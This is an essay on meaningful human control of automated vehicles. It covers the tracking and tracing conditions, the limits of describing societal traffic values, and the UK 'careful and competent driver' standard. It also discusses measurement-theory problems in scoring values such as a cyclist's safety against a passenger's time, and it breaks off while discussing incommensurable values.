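# Quantifying Meaningful Human Control: The Limits of Modelling Societal Values in Automated Driving

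## What meaningful human control means for an automated vehicle

An automated system is under meaningful human control (MHC) when its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people concerned, and when at least one person understands the system and is accountable for what it does. The term comes from the political debate on weapons. Philosophers and engineers have since extended it to automated vehicles (AVs), in which a technical system does some or all of the driving.

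An automated vehicle on a city street comes up behind a slow cyclist. It can stay behind or pass. If it passes, it can go now or after the next oncoming car, and it can leave the cyclist one metre of room or two. The cyclist wants to avoid being hit or frightened, the passenger wants to get to work, and the drivers queuing behind have their own wishes. The government also has a rule about overtaking. In an ordinary car, the driver weighs all this, steers, and is the obvious person to question if the mirror hits the cyclist's arm. In a fully automated car, the manoeuvre comes from software that engineers finished months earlier, without knowing this street or this cyclist, and the passenger may have been reading instead of watching the road.

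Someone should nevertheless be in control of that manoeuvre and answerable for it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains MHC as the right kind of control to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Such a gap leaves an injured cyclist with nobody to hold to account. It can also mean that nobody saw it as their job to prevent the accident.

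SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2, a person drives and supervises any active support functions. At levels 3 to 5, the system drives while it is engaged, though at level 3 the person in the driver's seat must take over on request.

### Origin in the debate on weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval of each strike. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, called on the UK government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The government had already promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 objected that this promise excluded very little, because a person sets the parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. The paper listed three requirements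 for meaningful human control. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the objectives and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Governments are still arguing about how to regulate autonomous weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed on two years of work towards an international instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

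Meaningful human control won wide support as a principle before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that without a detailed theory, policymakers could not derive regulations from the principle and designers could not derive guidelines. They first explained why some simple definitions are inadequate. A person's presence in the process is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence it, and may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Causing the outcome intentionally may not be enough either, if the person does not understand what the system can do.

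Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons held that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a person can control an effect from far away and ahead of time. But they doubted that existing procedures would be enough, because a commander can follow every step and still misjudge the machine.

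On the 2018 account, an AV can overtake the cyclist unprompted and still be under MHC, and a driver who presses a button to confirm the manoeuvre without looking up adds nothing to that control. If control required a human act for each manoeuvre, an AV that overtakes by itself would be out of control by definition, and the remedy would be to add such a button.

The account builds on philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In their view, a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to leave the house, because the mechanism does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated automated systems as part of the mechanism through which people act. They concluded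 that MHC has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A reason here is any value, plan or intention that counts for or against a behaviour, such as avoiding harm or arriving on time. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to a thermometer, in which the mercury rises and falls with the temperature of the room but does not move when only the humidity changes.

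For a stricter definition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if things were different. For a vehicle, this means that its sensors and software would register a cyclist if one were ahead and would not if none were. MHC requires the vehicle to track people's reasons as well as these facts, so that if the relevant people had different reasons, its behaviour would change to match. The vehicle need not be infallible, and the two philosophers accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

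Suppose an AV is behind a cyclist and there is oncoming traffic in the other lane. It slows, waits until the lane clears, and then passes with plenty of room. It would wait for a longer gap if the cyclist were a wobbling child. If the street were empty, it would pass at once, because the passenger's wish to arrive also counts. This AV meets the tracking condition for meaningful human control because its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons.

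An AV that always holds the same line in its lane passes the cyclist at a comfortable distance on a wide street. On a narrow street, the same line brings its mirror within a hand's breadth of the cyclist's shoulder. The first pass was safe only because the road was wide; nobody's reason for protecting the cyclist influenced it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with the same defect, which successfully separated wolves from huskies but was found to be sorting the pictures by the snow in the background. One safe pass is therefore weak evidence of tracking, and an engineer has to know what the vehicle would have done on other streets.

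Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system under MHC may pursue bad goals, so tracking does not make a vehicle good. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack. An AV that passed cyclists closely because its owner enjoyed scaring them would be responding to its owner's reasons, but whether it met the tracking condition would depend on whose reasons are relevant, which the definition leaves open. Their partial answer for AVs is that the vehicle should always comply with the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes with unwritten conventions among road users, though possibly not with one driver's peculiar reading of them.

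Engineers can also change more than the vehicle. If it cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can build separate lanes to keep the two apart, and the vehicle may then be under MHC on those roads. The "system" in these definitions therefore includes the road, the rules and the people as well as the car.

### Tracing

Tracing is the condition that at least one person understands the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for what it does. That person may have designed the system, programmed it or put it to use, and does not have to be in the car.

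The idea has an older use in ethics. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of acting responsibly at that moment, but the responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from one person's earlier choice to the choices of the many people who design and use a system.

A safety engineer at the manufacturer might know from trials how late the cameras detect a cyclist against a low sun. If she also knows that an injured cyclist could rightly hold her to account, and has switched off automatic overtaking in those conditions, tracing succeeds through her, even though she will never see the street where the vehicle is driving.

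Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a vehicle that can normally complete a whole trip unaided, which the manufacturer's advertising emphasises. The driver must supervise at all times but need not hold the wheel, and the vehicle does not monitor whether the driver is alert. Suppose this vehicle meets a cyclist at dusk, towing a trailer that the software tends to misread. The engineers know about the trailer problem but regard any accident as the supervising driver's responsibility. The driver accepts that responsibility but believes that the car can detect everything. The condition fails because no one both understands the vehicle's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

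A liability clause would not fix this, because it would name somebody to blame without giving that person the understanding needed to prevent the accident. Preventing accidents is a large part of the purpose of tracing. The 2018 account therefore recommends changing training and licensing as well as the law, and studying whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do what designers expect of them.

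### Proximal and distal reasons

Tracking refers to the relevant reasons, and even one overtaking manoeuvre involves many. The car moves left in order to pass the cyclist, in order to reach the office by nine, in order to keep the passenger's job. All of these explain the same turn of the wheels. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, put such reasons in order on a proximity scale, which Mecacci had earlier helped to develop out of traffic psychology and the philosophy of action. Proximal reasons bear on the vehicle's behaviour closely; distal reasons bear on it remotely. For the cyclist the scale runs roughly like this, with the most proximal reason at the top:

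| Reason | Whose reason it typically is |
|---|---|
| Move left now | Driver |
| Get past this cyclist before the junction | Driver |
| Be at work by nine | Driver |
| Make vehicles leave a set distance when overtaking | Legislator |
| Protect people who are easily hurt in traffic | Society |

The rows differ in time and complexity. A distal reason usually comes earlier, covers more behaviour, and takes effect through the reasons above it. Only the relative order matters, so a person on Earth who steers a rover on Mars has a proximal intention even though the signal takes many minutes to arrive.

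The right-hand column lists agents, the people or bodies whose reasons count, and never includes the vehicle. Societal values, which are what a community considers important in traffic, such as safety, fairness and respect for law, sit at the distal end. Calvert and Mecacci also place regulations there, together with the softer values and norms from which regulations normally stem. These values seldom reach the vehicle directly. A value may be written into a statute, which a manufacturer then interprets and turns into code that sets how far the car keeps from a bicycle. Communities may also differ in their values. In Calvert and Mecacci's example, a society might allow more freedom to a driver rushing to an emergency room than to one who is late for work.

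A reason's place on the scale does not indicate its importance, so somebody has to add a policy that determines how the vehicle acts. Under one simple policy, the vehicle acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with any more distal reason, and follows the most proximal reason that remains. The car would therefore wait if the driver told it to squeeze past the cyclist, because that command conflicts with the legal distance. A different policy could give the driver more say. People still have to choose the policy, but the scale lets them state that choice clearly.

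### Operationalisation

Operationalisation means translating a concept into quantities that someone can compute or observe. Engineers want this because they can't design a vehicle to meet a requirement, or test whether it does, until someone has specified the requirement precisely. For example, "respect cyclists" is too vague to program, so engineers might replace it with "leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking", which a programmer can implement directly and an inspector can check by measuring the distance.

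Tracking and tracing lie somewhere between those two instructions. They are more definite than "meaningful", but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that an engineer still needs to know which person is relevant in a given situation and how a system could recognise a moral reason at all. Their own proposal describes general properties of a system, without numbers. One of these is a "moral operational design domain". Manufacturers already define the roads and conditions in which an automated system can function, and the proposal would add a boundary for what it ought to do there. For example, an AV may be technically able to pass a cyclist with thirty centimetres to spare on a street where it should stay behind.

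Calvert and Mecacci went further towards calculating MHC. They broke tracking down into agents, ranging from the driver to society, and those agents' reasons. They divided tracing into two parts. One is moral awareness, and the other is knowledge and capacity, including what a driver has learned from lessons and experience. They also treated MHC as a matter of degree, so that a system is under more MHC the more fully it meets the two conditions. This suggests a scale, and they went on to build a model that computes a value, or MHC score, for an AV overtaking a cyclist. How well the score represents MHC depends on what the modellers put into the model.

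## Why a complete description of societal values in traffic is out of reach

Calvert and Mecacci restricted the case they modelled, a car overtaking a cyclist, because "giving a full generic description is not feasible". A full description would require working out every element of the two diagrams in which they broke down tracking and tracing. Society's values, their example, are only one of those elements, and they judged that even extensive research on these values would capture only a small subset of reality.

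Calvert and Mecacci offered the view that a complete description is out of reach as a practical judgement and did not try to prove it. In their discussion they went further, calling a general quantitative version of MHC "challenging, if not impossible" because it would have to cover all human values and reasons. A task can be infeasible because it is too big, like counting the sand on a beach, or because no amount of work would complete it, like writing down the largest whole number. If describing societal values is merely too big a task, each new study that extends the model brings the description closer to completion, but if it is impossible, people will always have to make judgements that the description does not contain. Calvert and Mecacci invited other researchers to study the norms and values they had left out, so they presumably expected at least some progress.

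### The two diagrams

The tracking diagram divides into agents, from the driver to society, and their reasons, which follow the proximity scale. For example, a driver's plan to change lanes to leave the motorway is more proximal than a regulation.

The tracing diagram divides into "knowledge and capacity" and "moral awareness". A driver's knowledge comes from training, which may be formal, such as driving lessons, or informal, such as reading the car's manual, and from experience, which may be active or passive, regular or irregular. Capacity depends on the task, which can range from planning a route to making small steering corrections without thinking. Moral awareness requires the person in control to know generally accepted values and accept moral and legal responsibility for what the vehicle does.

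Society's values therefore appear in both diagrams, as reasons the vehicle should respond to (tracking) and as something the responsible person has to know (tracing). If the description of these values is incomplete, both conditions are incomplete too.

Calvert and Mecacci deliberately stopped dividing at this level. They warned that further branches would connect with one another and involve unproven theories, as well as concepts such as moral responsibility that philosophers have worked on for generations.

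### How one branch keeps dividing

Safety looks like the easiest value to describe, since almost everybody wants it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, sorted the considerations that eighteen experts raised into thirteen categories, one of which covers risk and safety. That category already contains at least these expectations:

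| Level of behaviour | What the experts expected of the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Normative (principles and social norms) | Adapt its speed where that is safer |
| Strategic (planning the trip) | Limit speed in pedestrian zones; make fewer manoeuvres; plan for sensor failure |
| Tactical (dealing with other road users) | Overtake and merge safely; keep a buffer around vulnerable people in anticipation; signal hazards early and brake for someone who breaks the rules; add to the buffer when something blocks the view |

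The last of these alone, the extra buffer, requires an engineer to decide what counts as a blocked view, which might be a parked van, a hedge, a bend or a low sun, and how much room to add and for whom. A parked van may hide a child, but if the car moves away from the van, it gets closer to a cyclist or oncoming traffic. It could slow down instead, though hard braking puts the driver behind at risk. Calvert and Mecacci also count a *feeling* of unsafety as something to avoid, so the right distance depends on what frightens people as well as what injures them, and different things will frighten a racing cyclist and a seven-year-old.

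Safety also overlaps with other categories. The experts brought up the protection of vulnerable road users under fairness as well as safety, and harsh braking under comfort. One expert pointed out that a vehicle that accepted no risk might never move. A complete description of safety therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given delay, and delay belongs to the category of efficiency.

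Suryana and colleagues classified reasons by thirteen categories, seven kinds of agent and four levels. The agents were lawmakers, designers, occupants, road users in general, vulnerable road users, local communities and the general public. The levels were the three in the table and an operational level for real-time control such as braking. A complete description could therefore have up to 364 cells (13 × 7 × 4). The experts mentioned nothing for at least twenty of the fifty-two combinations of category and level, and most of their expectations concerned only one or two kinds of agent. However, a single cell can hold several expectations, as the table shows.

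A well-funded team could fill in 364 cells, but none of the cells yet describes a traffic situation or specifies which of two conflicting reasons should prevail.

### The number of situations

Suppose that ten yes-or-no features describe an encounter with a cyclist, such as whether there is oncoming traffic, whether the road is wet and whether the rider is a child. Ten features allow 1,024 situations, and twenty allow more than a million. Most real features, such as speed and distance, are also matters of degree. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) cites this explosion of possible scenarios as one reason why systems that learn from examples have trouble generalising. Researchers could never find out what society values in each situation separately.

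One rule can cover countless traffic situations, so a description of societal values doesn't have to list them all. "Leave at least 1.5 metres" applies to every bicycle on every street, including in situations its author never imagined. The number of situations therefore makes a list impractical, but it doesn't show that rules would fail too. That would require an argument that no manageable set of rules gives the right answer in all those situations. Several philosophers have argued for something close to this, because they think how a fact bears on what to do depends on the other facts around it.

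### Context and uncodifiability

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and a reason against it in another. For example, a cyclist's comfort is normally a reason for a car to stay behind them. *CARE-Drive* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI models respond to human reasons when they make driving decisions, describes a narrow road where solid double lines forbid crossing into the other lane, so the vehicle follows the cyclist for a long time. Having a car behind them for that long makes the cyclist uncomfortable, so their comfort becomes a reason to pass.

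Holism would make any description much longer. If each of the thirteen categories of reason always had the same force, the description would need only thirteen numbers. If the force of each could depend on which of the other twelve were present, each could have up to 4,096 different forces, and the description could need 53,248 numbers. That table would still be finite, but the holist's more radical claim is that no list of relevant features can be complete, because anything about a situation might matter.

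Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that holism would make complete codification impossible. They discuss AI agents that carry out office tasks, such as answering a researcher's correspondence, but the reasoning also applies to vehicles. They treat holism as a working assumption and say what evidence would overturn it. If people kept revising their instructions over many deployments and the instructions settled into a stable general form, at least that domain would be codifiable. In the meantime, they favour the moderate position that an agent needs some general norms to respond to, even though no set of norms settles every case.

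John McDowell reached a similar conclusion by considering the person who judges. In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", he argued that nobody can reduce a good person's understanding of how to act to a set of rules. However carefully someone wrote the rules, and however many exceptions they added, there would still be cases in which applying them mechanically would strike that same person as wrong. For example, a programmer might start with "stay behind unless there are 1.5 metres to spare", then add an exception for a cyclist who pulls half onto the verge and waves the car through. But another cyclist might wave in the same way to greet a friend across the road, and the exception would wrongly let the car pass.

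The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar problem in written law, which he called open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car, but not clearly to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart gave two explanations. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The second explanation makes it especially hard to describe society's values completely. If a community has never considered whether a driverless car may mount an empty pavement to give a wobbling cyclist more room, it may have no view for research to discover until it decides. Hart also held that rules have a settled core of cases where nobody doubts how they apply, and most overtaking probably falls within it.

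Hart's second explanation and the strong form of holism would each, if sound, make a complete description impossible in principle. Moral generalists, who think morality rests on principles, dispute the holist's conclusion. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can itself state how the context matters. Under Britain's Highway Code, for example, a driver may not normally cross a solid white centre line, but may do so to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. McKeever and Ridge add that people with limited minds learn to make good moral judgements, so the conditions that can cancel or reverse a reason can't be endless, or nobody could have learned to recognise them.

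Brad Hooker defends a fairly short code of general rules that most people could learn and rely on each other to follow, including a rule to prevent disasters. His argument suits traffic, where people depend on predicting one another. Several experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed wanted automated vehicles to follow the rules for that reason.

If the generalists are right, a finite set of moral principles may exist, and the argument from holism fails. An engineer would still have much to do. Hooker's rules require judgement, for instance about what counts as a disaster and what to do when two duties conflict. McKeever and Ridge begin from principles with a protective clause, roughly that a fact is a reason for an action unless something else in the situation prevents it from being one. They regard fuller principles as an ideal to work towards. A person can already use this clause,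 but a programmer can't implement it until somebody lists what the "something else" might be.

### Learning values from driving data

Automated vehicles may not need a written list of societal values. People learn to drive considerately by watching and practising, and a machine that learns from enough examples of human driving might pick up the same sensitivity. This is a good answer to McDowell, because his claim that rules cannot replace judgement still allows for judgement to be learned.

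The data for such training exist. Gros and colleagues describe GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve that learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London to predict how a driving scene would continue. They object that people still have to supply a goal function, a mathematical criterion that the learning process uses to rank outcomes. People also choose the training data and the tests. For example, if they want a car that protects pedestrians, they may include many school zones and crossings in the data, then test whether the car stops for people at a crossing. Gros and colleagues also criticize deep learning for adapting poorly to new situations. They wrote that in 2024, and better systems may overcome this weakness, but people would still have to supply a goal function.

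Driving data also record what drivers did when they were tired, angry or late, so someone has to choose which drivers are worth imitating. The UK government made such a choice in its draft safety principles of June 2026. Data from human drivers should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This choice is sensible, but it builds a value judgement into the data before any learning begins.

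A trained network might therefore behave well without giving anyone the description that Calvert and Mecacci thought infeasible. An engineer could not look inside the network to find out how it weighs a cyclist's fright against a five-minute delay. She would have to test its behaviour from outside, which is the purpose of *CARE-Drive*. Learning may avoid the need to write everything down, but it would make it harder for the people responsible for the vehicle to understand what it will do, and tracing requires that understanding.

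### Whose reasons, and which kind

The definition of tracking refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people without specifying which reasons or which people those are. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls determining this a primary challenge and finds relevance hard to define outside a particular design context. Rain is relevant to how fast a car should go but not to a career recommendation. A car should follow its owner's instructions about the destination but ignore the owner's wish to cause a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. These judgements are easy to make once the case is known, but the general test behind them is much harder to state.

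The experts disagreed even within a single category. Under "cultural and norm adaptation", one wanted vehicles to adapt to local customs about who gives way, while another wanted them to uphold legal standards where local habits are unsafe. These views conflict only where local customs are unsafe, as in a town where drivers routinely squeeze past bicycles. Some disagreements are smaller than they appear. One expert suggested that Dutch and American cyclists behave differently at pedestrian crossings although both want to avoid harm, so their customs differ more than their values. A researcher would have to determine in each case whether people differ in their values or mainly in their customs.

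Disagreement alone does not make a description impossible, because a researcher can record that different groups hold opposing views. But she cannot derive a single set of instructions for the vehicle from that record without deciding whose view prevails. Baum and colleagues follow John Rawls in holding that reasonable people who deliberate carefully and in good faith may still reach different conclusions. If so, some disagreements would remain even after all the research was complete.

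Veluwenkamp raises a deeper difficulty about which kind of reason a system should track. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acts, and on an influential account it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is, on the dominant view, a fact that counts in favour of the action. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but if the day stays dry, she has no normative reason. People can be wrong about the facts, as she is, or about what those facts give them reason to do. A passenger who urges the car past a cyclist may not have seen the van coming round the bend. Another may see that the cyclist is frightened but not understand that this is a reason to hold back.

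Researchers on MHC had mostly written as though systems should track motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp quotes a 2018 paper by Calvert et al. that used "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour. He objects that MHC draws its appeal from theories of moral responsibility, which require normative reasons. Under these theories, a manipulated person who still acts on beliefs and desires is not in control, because he no longer recognises the good reasons that apply to him. A vehicle that carried out its owner's mistaken wishes would similarly fail to respond to good reasons.

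If Veluwenkamp is right, no survey of what people want, however large, can by itself completely describe the reasons that matter. Surveys record beliefs and desires, and somebody then has to make a moral judgement about which of these correspond to real reasons. Some philosophers do tie normative reasons to motivation, but several of them mean the motivation a person would have under ideal conditions, which a survey does not measure either. Suryana and colleagues adopted the normative definition for their study, although their evidence necessarily consists of what experts believe the reasons to be, which may be the best evidence available but can still be wrong.

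If the reasons to be tracked are normative, we must still ask whose reasons they are. On many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, the fact that a cyclist would be hurt is a reason for everybody equally, so tracking it would not single out anyone as responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that MHC is incompatible with such theories if tracking is to help assign responsibility. Baum and colleagues reply that a person's reasons depend on their roles. A research supervisor, for instance, has a commitment to her students that a stranger does not. One might likewise separate the reasons that apply to a vehicle's manufacturer from those that apply to a passenger or a legislator. But Baum and colleagues consider one person delegating work to one agent, whereas a car on a public road must respond to the reasons of many people in many roles, some of whom never chose to have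 anything to do with it.

### Values change

Calvert and Mecacci thought it unlikely that anyone could assign stable, absolute numbers to certain values, because values are subjective and variable. They proposed the more modest aim of comparing two instances of the same thing, such as whether one person is more aware of their responsibility than another.

Expectations of drivers change over time, as they did in Britain in January 2022, when a revision of the Highway Code introduced specific advice to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph. According to Gros and colleagues, Wayve collected the London data for GAIA-1 between 2019 and 2023, so the recordings include driving from before and after the revision. A system that learned equally from all the recordings would learn partly from drivers who had not yet received that advice.

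Change over time mostly means that a description of a community's values has to be updated. It rules out only a description meant to hold permanently. In principle, a community could have an accurate description this year and another next year, provided that someone could produce an accurate description at all. The need for updates still restricts MHC, because tracking requires the vehicle's behaviour to change when people's reasons change. A vehicle with a perfect but fixed set of values would meet this condition on the day of its release and gradually stop meeting it. Baum and colleagues therefore want the instructions for an AI agent to be open to revision and to challenge from other people, with their provisional parts clearly marked.

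### The careful and competent driver

Legislators have long regulated drivers by setting an open standard and leaving others to apply it, without a complete list of what good driving involves. Hart also discussed this method, and the duty to take "due care" was one of his examples. Courts work out what due care requires as cases come before them.

Parliament took this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is already the legal benchmark for assessing human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The responsible minister must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely by itself, and must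 report each year on how the authorised vehicles perform.

The statement was still a draft in the summer of 2026. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, proposed ten principles. The law firm CMS's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments. A United Nations Economic Commission for Europe regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same words, requiring safety at least equivalent to that of a "competent and careful human driver". In June the UK government expected that regulation to come into force in early 2027, if members adopted it.

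Attempts to define the careful and competent driver have had limited success. The government asked for evidence in 2025 and reported that no clear definition emerged. Respondents mostly named behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, controlling the vehicle well and obeying the law. Members of the public in government workshops gave the standard moderate support but often found it somewhat ambiguous. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane keeping, in which a careful and competent driver is someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This gives assessors a person to compare the vehicle with, though examiners still have to rely on their own judgement to recognise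 good driving.

The UK government also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft for three reasons. The first small deployments would not supply enough data to show whether a vehicle met the target, collision records vary in reliability between regions, and the results would arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. These objections concern the measurement of one part of safety, and the draft principles also cover much vaguer matters, such as being "considerate" around pedestrians and cyclists.

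Regulators have quantified careful driving only in situations where nobody's interests conflict. Suryana and colleagues discuss UN guidelines from 2023 that include reference models of a competent and careful driver. The models cover emergencies, such as another car cutting in, and use measures such as the time left before a collision. Everyone benefits if the vehicle avoids the crash. The models do not cover the everyday case in which a cyclist's comfort conflicts with a passenger's wish to save time and the rule against crossing a solid line.

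An open standard therefore lets a government regulate automated vehicles without first describing society's values completely, and it can accommodate new situations and changing expectations without a new Act. Ministers, inspectors and courts must then settle what the standard leaves open. The ten British principles are not ranked, so when "use the road in accordance with traffic laws" conflicts with consideration for a cyclist who has had a car behind her for two miles, someone has to decide which matters more.

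For a human driver, that decision can wait until something goes wrong and a court examines the one manoeuvre in its full circumstances. A manufacturer has to set the passing distance and waiting time in advance for every vehicle that runs the software, and an inspector who approves the result does not specify what those numbers should be.

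## What it takes to turn a value into a number

A manufacturer that programs how much room a car leaves when passing a cyclist weighs the cyclist's safety against the passenger's time, even if nobody writes this down. An engineer could make the trade-off explicit by giving each value a number and adding the numbers up. It is hard to choose the numbers so that their total still corresponds to something about safety and time, but measurement theorists have worked out fairly exactly when it does.

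### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it was possible to measure human sensations, such as loudness. Its nineteen members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. One member argued that a law about the intensity of sensations was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add two sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the committee was disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and distinguished four kinds of scale by how much one can change the numbers without losing information.

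| Scale | What the numbers record | Harmless changes | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any relabelling | Football players' shirt numbers | Counting cases |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
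| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | "Twice as much", percentages |

Each scale also permits whatever the rows above it permit.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this idea into a test for individual statements. They define a numerical statement as meaningful if no harmless change to the numbers, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, changes whether it is true. Suppose the highest temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today. Today's figure is 10% higher in Fahrenheit but about 15% higher in Celsius, where the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3. "Ten per cent hotter" therefore fails the test, because its truth depends on the scale. "January was warmer on average than February" passes, because converting every reading from one scale to the other cannot change which month has the higher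 mean.

Their approach requires anyone measuring a value to do two things. She must show that relations between the numbers match relations between the things measured, as "greater than" matches "longer than" for rods laid side by side. She must also find out how many other sets of numbers would match equally well. Both tasks are easy for the distance between a car and a bicycle, but for the value of the cyclist's safety, she may have only people's judgements that one manoeuvre is safer than another.

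### One set of judgements, three results

Suppose an automated vehicle behind a cyclist can either pass at once through a tight gap (option X) or follow for half a minute and pass where the road is slightly wider (option Y). A panel rates X low on the cyclist's safety and high on the passenger's time, and Y middle on both. An engineer then replaces these words with numbers and adds them up for each option.

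| Code for low, middle, high | Option X | Option Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | X ahead |
| 1, 4, 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Y ahead |

All three codes represent the same panel judgements and put low below middle and middle below high, so they are equally correct on an ordinal scale. X comes out ahead whenever the step from middle to high is bigger than the step from low to middle, but the panel didn't judge the size of the steps. Even the code 1, 2, 3 isn't neutral, because it makes the steps equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* similarly notes that when a questionnaire asks people to rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that moving from 5 to 6 adds as much agreement as moving from 6 to 7.

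Order alone settles some choices. An option that the panel rated middle on safety and high on time would beat both X and Y under any code, because it is at least as good as each of them on both values and better on one. Three grades and two values give nine combinations, which form thirty-six pairs, and order settles twenty-seven of them. That share falls quickly as the number of values grows. With thirteen values, one for each category of reason that Suryana and colleagues found, order would settle only about one pair in a hundred if all combinations of grades were equally common.

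Even if the panel also established that the steps were equal within each value, giving safety and time each an interval scale of 1, 2, 3, either X or Y could still have the higher total, because each scale has its own arbitrary unit. If the engineer doubles the numbers for time, X gets seven and Y gets six. If she doubles the numbers for safety, X gets five and Y gets six. Suppes and Zinnes reach a similar result about adding people's heights to their weights, where the answer depends on the choice of units. To add safety to time, the engineer needs an exchange rate between them, and in a model this rate is the weight.

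Multiplying the two numbers would avoid that problem, since doubling every number for time doubles the product for both options. But multiplication requires a true zero. With the code 1, 2, 3, X scores 1 × 3 = 3 and Y scores 2 × 2 = 4. Adding ten to every safety number makes no difference on an interval scale, but X would then score 11 × 3 = 33 and Y 12 × 2 = 24, which reverses their ranking.

Not everyone accepts these rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who rely on the four types ignore old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Michell (2020) rejects the representational theory behind the rules, which holds that numbers measure things by representing the relations between them. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get useful results by averaging ordinal data, and he saw little use in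 forbidding it. But a psychologist who averages test answers can check whether the average predicts something, such as later performance at work. An engineer who adds scores for safety and time has no later event to show whether X deserved six points. Two codes for the same judgements would still give the vehicle opposite instructions, whatever she calls the scale.

### Values without a common unit

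There may be no correct answer to how much time a given gain in safety is worth. Philosophers call two things incommensurable when they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Some use the word when people can say which thing is better but not by how much. Joseph Raz uses it for a more radical case, in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good.

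The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but Raz thinks it would not be. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

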